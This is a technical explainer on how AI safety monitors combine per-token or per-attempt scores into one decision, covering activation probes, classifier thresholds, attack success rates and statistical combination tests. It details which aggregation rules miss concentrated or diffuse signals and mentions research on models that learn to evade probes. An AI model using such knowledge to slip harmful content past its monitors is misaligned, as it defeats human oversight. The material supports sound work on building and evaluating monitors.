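# Max, mean and quantile aggregation in AI safety metrics

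## How many scores become one safety metric

Aggregation is the step in a safety measurement that turns many scores into one. A detector may score every word of a conversation, and a test of a language model may record thousands of attempts to make the model misbehave, but the scores must lead to a single decision, such as whether to stop the conversation or release the model. The function that reduces the scores to one number is the *aggregation rule*, usually the mean, the maximum or a quantile such as the 99th percentile. Each unit that yields a score is a *component*, whether it is a token, a layer, an attention head, a prompt, an attempt or an entire monitor. Researchers call the step *pooling* when the components are tokens. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same scores.

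### A monitor that scores every token

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. The chatbot was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Like other language models, it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of *layers*. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each one revises a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. Each layer also contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, each linking tokens in its own pattern.

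A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise some property of the text. Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate classifier to each layer without changing the network. A *monitor* is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm. Both probes and second language models that read the conversation can serve as monitors.

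McKenzie and colleagues placed their probe at layer 31. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations $x_i$ of token $i$ by learned weights $w$ and sums the products to give the token a score $s_i = w \cdot x_i$. A conversation of 500 tokens has 500 scores, but the monitor has to make a single decision. Individual words can strongly affect that decision. The probe rated a harmless message about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

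The monitor raises an alarm when the aggregate score exceeds a *threshold*. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so choosing one requires deciding how much weight to give each error. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses when setting thresholds for Google's model.

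To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses it instead of accuracy because accuracy needs a threshold, and no single threshold is comparable across probes whose scores lie on different scales. But the AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high for any operator to accept. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the probe should not act alone and made it the first stage of a *cascade*,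 in which a monitor that uses little compute passes only some cases to one that uses more. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) still measures the area under the ROC curve, but plots false alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the low rates more weight.

### The family of rules

Let the scores be $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$ be the same scores sorted from the highest down. The mean and the maximum are

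$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{max} = s_{(1)}.$$

The *quantile* at level $q$ is the smallest value with at least a share $q$ of the scores at or below it:

$$Q_q = \text{the } \lceil qn \rceil\text{-th lowest score}.$$

The median is $Q_{0.5}$. A high quantile excludes a fixed share of the highest scores, but only if there are enough scores for that share to contain at least one. With fewer than 100 tokens, the 99th percentile under this definition is the maximum. Many software packages instead interpolate between neighbouring scores and return a slightly lower value.

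The mean of the top $k$ discards everything except the $k$ highest scores:

$$\text{top-}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}.$$

The mean of the $k$ highest of $n$ scores equals the maximum at $k=1$ and the ordinary mean at $k=n$. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) adopted a version of it because a few alarming technical terms in harmless biology questions could trigger earlier probes. The method averages the scores in every window of 16 consecutive tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest window averages. This is meant to stop the monitor from raising an alarm unless several windows score high. However, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight highest may all contain the same spike. Most of the protection against a single stray token comes from averaging within each window, which divides the spike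 by 16.

The *softmax-weighted mean* keeps every score but gives higher ones exponentially more weight:

$$S_\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. When $\tau$ is very large, every exponent is close to zero, so all weights approach $1/n$ and the result approaches the mean. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the weight of the highest score approaches one and the result approaches the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5, but the effect of that value depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, a temperature of 5 would give the same weights as 0.5 did before.

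Under this rule, unlike the mean, maximum, quantile and top-$k$ mean, raising a score can lower the aggregate. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on finding faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, derives the rate at which $S_\tau$ changes with one score as $w_i\,(1 + (s_i - S_\tau)/\tau)$, which is negative for any score more than $\tau$ below the aggregate. For example, at a temperature of 1, one token with a score of 9 and nine tokens with a score of 0 give an aggregate of 8.99. Raising the nine zeros to 5 makes the text look more suspicious, but the aggregate drops to 8.43 because those nine tokens now take weight away from the top one.

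*Attention pooling* also computes a weighted average, but it learns the weights separately from the scores, so the highest-scoring token may not get the most weight. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" received a high-stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

In a *k-of-m vote*, finally, each of $m$ components casts a vote when its score exceeds a threshold $t$, and the monitor raises an alarm when at least $k$ of them do:

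$$\text{alarm if } \#\{i : s_i > t\} \ge k.$$

At least $k$ of $m$ scores exceed a threshold $t$ exactly when the $k$-th highest score exceeds $t$. Voting with a common threshold is therefore equivalent to applying that threshold to a quantile of the scores. Requiring one vote uses the maximum, and requiring all $m$ votes uses the minimum.

When high scores are good, the minimum replaces the maximum. A chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, so systems that grade each step commonly judge the chain by its lowest score or, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also notes, by the product of the step probabilities.

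Suppose a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and each request succeeds on exactly one attempt. The *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which an attack obtains the harmful behaviour, is 10% if each attempt counts as a case and 100% if each request does. The first figure is the mean over all attempts. The second takes the maximum over the ten attempts at each request, then the mean over requests. Both figures depend on each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

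### Ten tokens, two texts

Two invented ten-token texts show how much the rules can disagree. In text A, one token scores 9 and the other nine score 0. In text B, every token scores 2.

| Rule | Text A | Text B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 2 | B |
| Median | 0 | 2 | B |
| 90th percentile | 0 | 2 | B |
| Mean of the top 5 | 1.8 | 2 | B |
| Mean of the top 3 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature 20 | 1.3 | 2 | B |
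| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature 5 | 3.6 | 2 | A |
| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature 1 | 9.0 | 2 | A |
| Maximum | 9 | 2 | A |

Text A carries a *concentrated signal*, evidence that sits in a few components, while text B carries a *diffuse signal*, evidence spread weakly over many. The ranking of the two texts flips between the top 4 and the top 5, and at a temperature of about 9.5. The 90th percentile gives the same ranking as the mean rather than the maximum, because in ten scores it is the second highest, and text A's second-highest score is 0.

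The threshold has to move with the rule. A threshold of 5 catches text A under the maximum and neither text under the mean.

Arithmetic alone can't determine which ranking is right, because that depends on how harm appears in the scores. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) starts from the assumption, natural in medical imaging, that a slide is malignant if at least one patch of it is. If a text is likewise harmful when at least one of its tokens is, the text's true label is the maximum of its tokens' true labels. The maximum of the *estimated* scores may still not be the best estimate of that label, because estimates contain errors, and each additional token is another chance for a score to cross the threshold by mistake. The assumption also doesn't always hold. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, which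 is how McKenzie and colleagues explain why their mean, softmax and attention probes did best overall.

### What the word "max" leaves open

A methods section that names only "max pooling" has not yet specified a rule. At least three further choices can change the result.

One choice is which components to include. Bajwa and Poesio trained a deception probe on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top, describes the assistant as honest or deceptive. They used only the tokens of the assistant's reply, 7 out of 56 in their example, because a probe that read the system prompt could have learned to detect only the word "deceptive". For a probe of high-stakes situations, they also removed the formatting tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, were identical in both classes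 and diluted the pooled signal.

How much such filler distorts the metric depends on the aggregation rule. Adding ten formatting tokens that score 0 to each of the two texts above halves both means and leaves both maxima unchanged. It also lowers the median of text B from 2 to 0, so the two texts now have the same median. The maximum is vulnerable to high-scoring filler instead, because if one formatting token scored 10, it would set the maximum of every text.

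A probe should also be scored on the same token positions it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a test of probes trained on the last token of each text. Taking the maximum score over all tokens did worse than scoring the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The experiment did not include probes trained on all tokens, so it gives evidence against the mismatch but little evidence about the maximum itself.

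Another choice is whether to pool activations and then score, or to score and then pool. Under the mean, a linear probe gives the same answer either way:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot x_i.$$

With the maximum, pooling activations before scoring can give a different result from scoring each token and taking the highest score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes max pooling as taking the largest value of each activation separately across the text. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The pooled list is (3, 3), which matches neither token. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives each token a score of 3 but gives the pooled list 6. With weights (1, −1), the tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3, but the pooled list scores 0. Pooling first can therefore raise an alarm that no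 token's score supports, or miss one that a token's score would have raised.

Two different procedures are called "max." The "max" probe of McKenzie and colleagues scores each token and takes the highest score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, take the max of the activations first and then score the result. Comparing the two papers' "max" figures would therefore mean comparing different rules.

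Even with the mean, it matters whether averaging comes before or after a nonlinear step. Many probes end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any score to a value between 0 and 1 so that it can be read as a probability. For text A, the sigmoid of the mean score is 0.71, while the mean of the ten sigmoids is 0.55, because the sigmoid caps the one high token's score at just under 1. Text B gets 0.88 both ways. Ilse and colleagues call the mean a bad way to combine scores but a possible way to combine activations. The two methods give the same result for a linear probe that averages raw scores, so their warning applies only when a sigmoid or some other nonlinear layer comes between the activations and the scores.

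Some monitors aggregate before scoring in training and after scoring in operation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe on the mean activation of each text, which needs only one list of numbers per example. They found that the mean did badly on long inputs, where a dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of the text. For evaluation they therefore scored every token, smoothed the scores with a running average and took the maximum. *Neural Chameleons* (2025), a study of models that learn to evade probes, aggregates the scores of its token-level probes twice. It averages them over the text within each layer, then combines the layers by mean or maximum, so "max" in that paper refers only to how the layers are combined.

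The remaining choice is whether to apply the threshold before or after aggregation. The order makes no difference for the maximum and the quantile, for the same reason that the vote is equivalent to a quantile, but it matters for the mean. In the ten-token example, text B has the higher mean score, but the share of tokens above 5 is 0.1 for text A and 0 for text B. If the token threshold is lowered to 1, text B ranks higher again, with 1.0 against 0.1.

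In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) apply the threshold first. They study how models represent concepts such as "animal" or "joy", and count a token as evidence only if its score lies in the extreme upper tail. In one set of images, even at the most favourable layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token in that upper tail. Detection from the tail alone improved on competing methods by up to 14 points of F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The percentile here comes from a large pool of tokens and is used to judge single tokens. "Quantile" can also refer to a percentile over the tokens of one text, which is a different quantity.

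A monitor can also use the maximum implicitly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the answers of Anthropic's Claude models as they are written. It counts an attack as stopped if the score crosses the threshold at any point, which amounts to checking the maximum over all positions so far. One stray token could then block a harmless answer, so the system first smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. The paper also uses softmax weights with a temperature, but only to set how much each position counts in the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), not to combine scores in a live conversation.

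## What happens to false alarms and misses as components multiply

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any position crosses the threshold gives every harmless token its own chance to trigger it. Let $a$ be the probability that one harmless component scores above the threshold. If the components are independent, all $n$ of them stay below it with probability $(1-a)^n$, so the false alarm rate for the whole input is

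$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.1%, which sounds strict. The monitor then flags 9.5% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000.

### How fast the threshold has to rise

To hold the overall false alarm rate at $\alpha$, solve the same expression for the rate that each component may have:

$$a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}.$$

This is the Šidák correction, after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák. The simpler Bonferroni correction, $a=\alpha/n$, gives almost the same value.

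The threshold that produces this rate depends on how harmless scores are distributed. Suppose they follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a score of 3 lies three standard deviations above the harmless average. An overall false alarm rate of 1% then requires these thresholds for the maximum:

| Components $n$ | Allowed rate per component | Threshold | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
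|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 5.26 |

The last column comes from the shape of the bell curve. Far from the centre, the probability of exceeding $t$ is close to $e^{-t^2/2}/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$. Setting this equal to $\alpha/n$ and taking logarithms gives

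$$\frac{t^2}{2} \approx \ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} - \ln\left(t\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

For large $n$ the first term dominates, so the threshold grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. At 10,000 components the three terms are 9.2, 4.6 and 2.5, so the threshold is still about half a standard deviation above $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The highest harmless score grows at the same rate. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) gives its typical value as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ minus a small correction, with a spread that shrinks as $n$ grows.

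When scores are normally distributed, the threshold for the maximum has to rise only slightly to keep the false alarm rate constant as components are added. Going from 100 tokens to a million raises it by 1.9 standard deviations. But an operator who leaves the threshold at the 100-token value of 3.72 will flag 63% of harmless 10,000-token texts.

### How a signal moves each rule

Now let $k$ of the $n$ components carry a signal that raises each of their scores by $m$ standard deviations. The mean of all the scores rises by $km/n$. Its own standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in those units it moves by

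$$\frac{km/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{km}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

At a 1% false alarm rate, the mean detects the signal with probability $\Phi(km/\sqrt{n}-2.33)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Only the product of $k$ and $m$ matters, so ten tokens shifted by 1 and one token shifted by 10 are equally likely to be detected.

The maximum misses the signal only if every component, shifted or not, stays below the threshold $t$. It therefore detects with probability

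$$1-(1-a)^{n-k}\,\Phi(t-m)^k.$$

With one shifted component, the probability of an alarm is about 1% while $m$ is small, passes one half when $m$ reaches $t$, and is close to 1 when $m$ is two standard deviations above $t$.

A quantile works like a vote, so what counts is how many scores exceed the threshold. For independent scores, as Majumdar and colleagues show, that number follows a binomial distribution. The 99th percentile of 10,000 scores is the 101st highest, so an alarm needs at least 101 scores above the threshold. A threshold of 2.41 makes this happen in 1% of harmless texts, which have 79 such scores on average. Shifting $k$ components by $m$ adds

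$$k\,[\Phi(t)-\Phi(t-m)]$$

to the expected count. This can never exceed $k$, however large the shift. A signal in fewer than about 22 tokens can't give the 99th percentile an even chance of detection, no matter how extreme those tokens are.

### Three signals in 10,000 tokens

The table gives the probability that each rule detects each of three signals in a text of 10,000 independent normal scores. The thresholds are 0.0233 for the mean, 2.41 for the 99th percentile and 4.75 for the maximum, each set to give a 1% false alarm rate.

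| Signal | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token shifted by 6 | about 1% | about 1% | 89% |
| All tokens shifted by 0.05 | over 99% | 15% | just over 1% |
| Fifty tokens shifted by 2 | 9% | 30% | 15% |

The single token raises the mean by only 0.06 of the mean's standard deviation and adds one to the 79 scores that the percentile counts. But its expected score of 6 is 1.25 above the threshold for the maximum, so it crosses that threshold in 89% of cases.

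A shift of 0.05 in every token would be too small to detect in any one token, but across 10,000 tokens it moves the mean by 5 of its standard deviations. It raises the expected number of tokens above 2.41 from 79 to 91, still short of the 101 needed for an alarm. Detection by the maximum barely improves, because the shift is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 4.75 to 4.70.

The fifty tokens move the mean by exactly one standard deviation. Each has a 34% chance of exceeding 2.41, so they raise the expected number of tokens above that threshold to 96. Each also has a 0.3% chance of exceeding 4.75, which across fifty tokens gives the maximum its 15% detection rate. None of the three rules does well here, and the quantile rule's 30% detection rate depends partly on the choice of the 99th percentile. The 99.9th percentile would detect the fifty tokens about 36% of the time, but the shift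 in all tokens only 3% of the time.

Longer sequences make concentrated signals harder to detect with the maximum and diffuse signals easier to detect with the mean. When one token is shifted by 6, the maximum's detection rate falls from 99% at 100 tokens to 89% at 10,000 and 65% at a million, because the threshold rises with length while the shift stays the same. When every token is shifted by 0.05, the mean's detection rate rises from 3% at 100 tokens to nearly 100% at 10,000.

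*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) examines when the maximum and the sum of squared scores, the statistic behind the analysis of variance, stop being adequate. To detect a shift in one of $n$ components, the sum of squares requires a shift of order $n^{1/4}$, while the maximum requires one of order $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For an even chance of detection in the 10,000-token text, the shift must be about 4.75 with the maximum, 18 with the sum of squares and 233 with the plain mean.

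They also proved that the sum of squares is close to optimal when more than about $\sqrt{n}$ components carry the signal, and that the maximum is optimal when fewer than about $n^{1/4}$ do. For 10,000 tokens, those limits are 100 and 10. These figures are only rough guides because the proofs concern very large $n$, but the fifty tokens are well inside the range between them.

### Correlated scores

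Tokens in one text share a topic and a style, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean is then

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n},$$

which approaches $\rho$ rather than zero as $n$ grows. Averaging removes the noise that is particular to each token but leaves the noise that all tokens share.

Even a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$ between token scores gives the mean of 10,000 scores a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times its value under independence, and adding more tokens of the same text would not noticeably reduce it. The old threshold of 0.0233 would flag 41% of harmless texts. Raising it to 0.234 restores the 1% false-alarm rate, but the shift of 0.05 in every token is now only half a standard deviation, so the mean detects it about 3% of the time instead of over 99%.

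The same correlation barely changes the maximum's false alarm rate, which remains about 1% at a threshold of 4.75 because the shared noise is small compared with the distance a single score must cover to reach that threshold. When positive correlation is stronger, the Šidák threshold is higher than necessary because false crossings are concentrated in fewer texts.

Correlation can also be local, with each token's score resembling those of nearby tokens but not distant ones. Majumdar and colleagues argue that if the correlation fades over about $\xi$ positions, one can cut the sequence into $n/\xi$ roughly independent blocks. The overall maximum is then the largest of the block maxima. In the extreme case where tokens come in groups of ten with identical scores, 10,000 tokens contain only 1,000 separate scores. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate drops from 4.75 to 4.26, and the maximum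 detects a group shifted by 6 about 96% of the time. With weaker local correlation, the threshold lies between those two values.

The same grouping multiplies the mean's standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$, and detection of the 0.05 shift falls to about 23%. A longer text still helps, unlike with shared noise.

Majumdar and colleagues stress that no general theory covers sequences that are correlated over their whole length. They can solve some cases, including the random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus fresh noise. Its expected maximum grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and is about 80 after 10,000 steps of standard deviation 1. A running total of token scores behaves like this, so a threshold meant for the maximum of separate scores would be useless for the maximum of their running total.

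### Heavy tails

The maximum's threshold grows slowly when scores are normally distributed, because extreme values are then very rare. They are far more common when scores have a *heavy tail*. If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$ (where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, not the false alarm rate), Majumdar and colleagues show that the typical maximum grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of the square root of $\log n$.

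If scores exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x$ above 1, their standard deviation is finite, about 0.87, and a histogram might not look alarming. But keeping the maximum's false alarm rate at 1% requires a threshold 3.6 standard deviations above the average for one component, 23 for 100, 114 for 10,000 and 533 for a million. A token shifted by six standard deviations would almost always be missed among 100 or more. If the operator assumed normal scores and set the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average, a harmless text of 10,000 tokens would contain about 57 tokens above the threshold.

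Extreme scores affect the 99th percentile much less than the max. Its threshold for 10,000 of these scores is 4.1 standard deviations above the average, and making the most extreme scores ten times larger would not move it, because the percentile depends on how many scores lie above it and not on their size. The mean also keeps roughly its usual threshold, as long as the variance is finite. With $\alpha$ at 2 or below, the variance is infinite and a single score can dominate the mean too.

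Passing each score through a sigmoid limits how far one stray token can shift the mean, as in the ten-token example. It doesn't change which texts the maximum flags, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, provided the threshold is passed through the sigmoid too.

### One threshold for inputs of unequal length

A monitor usually applies one threshold to texts of every length, so its false alarm rate varies with length, in a different way for each rule. Suppose we apply the thresholds above, which are right for 10,000 independent normal scores, to harmless texts of other lengths. The maximum flags 0.01% of texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with a million. The mean flags short texts more often than long ones. Its standard deviation in a 100-token text is 0.1, so chance alone lifts it above 0.0233 in 41% of cases, while a million-token text practically never triggers it.

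The 99th percentile behaves more like the mean than the max. In a 100-token text it is the second-highest score, so it exceeds 2.41 only when at least two scores do, which happens in 19% of harmless texts.

Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* traces the mistake behind the mean's bias to the twelfth century. English officials checked the mint by weighing about 100 coins together and allowed a deviation of 1/400. In 1730 Abraham de Moivre showed that the variation of such a total grows with the square root of the number of coins, not in proportion to it. A tolerance suited to one coin is therefore ten times too wide for the average of 100. Likewise, a threshold on the mean that suits short texts is too loose for long ones. It still gives few false alarms, but it misses diffuse signals that the extra tokens would have revealed.

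The remedy is to compare each aggregate score with the scores of harmless texts of similar length, or equivalently to let the threshold depend on $n$. The formulas above give that dependence only for independent normal scores, so in practice operators have to estimate it from data.

### Tests for an unknown pattern of signal

An operator rarely knows whether a failure will appear in one token, in fifty or in all of them. Statisticians face the same problem when they combine the results of many experiments, and their tests for it start from *p-values*. The p-value of a component is the probability that a harmless component would score at least as high. If harmless scores are standard normal, a score of 2.33 has a p-value of 1%. When the assumed distribution of harmless scores is correct, harmless p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

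Some of the resulting tests are equivalent to the familiar rules. Taking the smallest p-value is the same as taking the maximum score. Stouffer's method, which *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) describes among the traditional tests, converts each p-value into a normal score and adds the scores, so it is equivalent to the mean when the original scores are normal.

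**Fisher's combination.** Ronald Fisher multiplied the p-values together. His 1932 description, which Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012) reproduces, concerns sets of tests in which "few or none can be claimed individually as significant" but which look suspicious as a whole. The product of p-values is not itself a p-value, so it needs a reference distribution. Brainder derives it by taking logarithms. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $-2\ln p$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum

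$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

follows one with $2n$ degrees of freedom, provided the components are independent.

The logarithm gives small p-values more weight than the mean does, but not enough to find a single one among thousands. Of the three signals above, Fisher's test detects the one token about 2% of the time, the shift in all tokens nearly 99% and the fifty tokens about 24%. It detects the shift almost as often as the mean does, and the fifty tokens more than twice as often. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes it as suited to dense signals, because when every p-value carries signal, no other way of combining them is more efficient in the limit of large samples.

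*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a statistic for cases between those that suit the maximum and those that suit the mean. Its name and idea come from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how many standard deviations the observed share of significant results is above the expected share.

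At one fixed level this is a vote among the components, and so close kin to a quantile. But the right level depends on the signal, as the difference between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles showed. Donoho and Jin therefore searched over all levels up to some limit $\alpha_0$ and kept the largest excess. With the p-values sorted from the smallest up, the statistic is

$$HC=\max_{1\le i\le \alpha_0 n}\ \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

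When weak shifts of size $m$ affect a small share of components, the best place to look for an excess of high scores is often near $2m$ rather than $m$. Fewer of the shifted scores get that far, but harmless scores become rare even faster.

Donoho and Jin compared tests on $n$ components, letting the share of shifted components shrink as $n^{-\beta}$ and the shift grow as $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. For every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, there is a threshold value of $r$ below which no test can succeed as $n$ goes to infinity. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above that threshold and does not require $\beta$ or $r$ as inputs. The maximum does as well only when signals are very sparse, with $\beta$ of at least 3/4, and Fisher's test fails throughout the range they studied.

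Detection rates approach these guarantees slowly as the number of tokens grows. The fifty tokens in 10,000 correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.58, at which higher criticism should in theory succeed from a shift of roughly 1.2 and the maximum from 1.5. Yet at a shift of 2, the maximum's detection rate is only 15%, lower than that of Fisher's test, which should fail in theory. Increasing the number of tokens to a million with $\beta$ and $r$ fixed raises the maximum's rate only to about 25%. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the sample sizes needed close to the boundary can be enormous, and their simulation used a million scores.

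The smallest p-value can also make the higher criticism statistic very large by chance, which forces the threshold up. Donoho and Jin recommend a variant that takes the maximum only over p-values above $1/n$. This helps with moderately sparse signals but loses sensitivity to a signal in a single token. A token shifted by 6 has a p-value of about one in a billion, so the variant excludes it from the maximum. The token then only adds one to the count at the other levels, which raises the statistic by at most about 1.

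Text watermarks provide a test of these ideas on language-model tokens. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which someone with the secret key can check token by token. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people edit the text and turn some of its tokens into noise. The standard detector for the watermark used in the paper adds up $-\ln p$ over the tokens, which is equivalent to Fisher's combination. The paper's alternative belongs to a family of truncated tests that includes higher criticism.

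They modelled a text of $n$ tokens in which a share $n^{-p}$ of the tokens keeps its signal and the unpredictability of each token shrinks as $n^{-q}$. Sums work only if $q+p$ is below 1/2. The truncated tests work whenever $q+2p$ is below 1, and no test works when it is above 1. The truncated tests also did better in experiments with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. At a *sampling temperature* of 0.1, at which the model nearly always chooses its most likely word, few tokens carry much signal. With 400 unedited tokens and a 1% false alarm rate, the sums missed about 60% of watermarked texts and the best truncated test missed about 30%.

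At a temperature of 0.7, the signal is spread over many tokens, and nearly all the methods reached a 1% miss rate within about 50 tokens. With random edits at that temperature, the truncated test's miss rate was on average only 0.02 higher than that of the Fisher-type sum. The gain from an adaptive test thus depended on the signal being concentrated.

**The Cauchy combination test.** Fisher's test needs independent components, and higher criticism compares the sorted p-values with reference values that are wrong when components are correlated. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, designed a statistic that tolerates correlation:

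$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tan\left[(0.5-p_i)\,\pi\right].$$

The tangent turns an evenly spread p-value into a Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of several such variables has the same Cauchy distribution as each one, whether they are independent or all identical. Liu and Xie proved that for correlations in between, the far tail of $T$ still approaches the Cauchy tail, provided every pair of underlying scores is jointly normal. The p-value of the whole test is then $1/2-\arctan(T)/\pi$.

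For a small p-value the tangent is close to $1/(\pi p)$, so the smallest few p-values dominate the sum. A single component can trigger an alarm when its p-value falls below about $\alpha/n$, the Bonferroni threshold for the maximum. The Cauchy test therefore detects the single shifted token about as often as the maximum does. Several moderately small p-values can also add up to an alarm, which can't happen with the maximum. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under some regularity conditions, the test is at least as powerful as one based on the smallest p-value as the number of components goes to infinity.

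Liu and Xie compared the tests in simulations with 20 to 60 components, of which 5% to 20% carried a signal. The maximum was hardly affected by correlation but lost considerable power when the signals were not very sparse and the correlation was weak. Higher criticism lost substantial power as correlation rose. The Cauchy test was rarely far behind the best test. On genetic data it finished in about 10 seconds, while the other tests needed nearly 12 days of repeated shuffling to account for the correlations.

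If a monitor uses the Cauchy combination test, text that looks exceptionally harmless in one place could hide an alarm in another. Liu and Xie computed p-values from the size of a score regardless of its sign, but in a monitor only high scores should raise an alarm, so the p-values are one-sided. An extremely low score then has a p-value close to 1 and contributes a large negative number to the sum. For example, a token with a p-value of $1-10^{-8}$ would cancel one with a p-value of $10^{-8}$.

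Aggregated p-values can also be made valid under any form of dependence by multiplying them by a correction factor, which differs sharply between rules. Vovk and Wang (2012) show in *Combining p-values via averaging* that twice the arithmetic mean of the p-values is always a valid combined p-value, as is $e$ times their geometric mean. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists the corresponding rule for a quantile, which multiplies the $k$-th smallest of $n$ p-values by $n/k$.

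For the maximum, this rule is the Bonferroni correction and leaves the threshold for 10,000 tokens at 4.75. For the 99th percentile, the threshold rises from 2.41 to 3.72. The arithmetic mean of the p-values, which is about 50% for harmless text, would have to fall to 0.5%, so nearly every token would have to look alarming on its own. A diffuse signal as weak as a shift of 0.05 could not pass such a test. Detecting such a signal requires some knowledge of how the scores vary together.

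All of these tests also discard the order of the components, at least when the components carry equal weights. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) points this out for tests that compare the whole distribution of token scores with the one expected by chance. Ten high scores in a single sentence count the same as ten scattered over a long document. If harmful content tends to come in passages, averaging neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum uses information that these tests discard. With independent noise, the average of 16 scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so a passage of 16 tokens each shifted by 2 stands out as much as a single token shifted by 8.

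## Pooling over tokens in short texts

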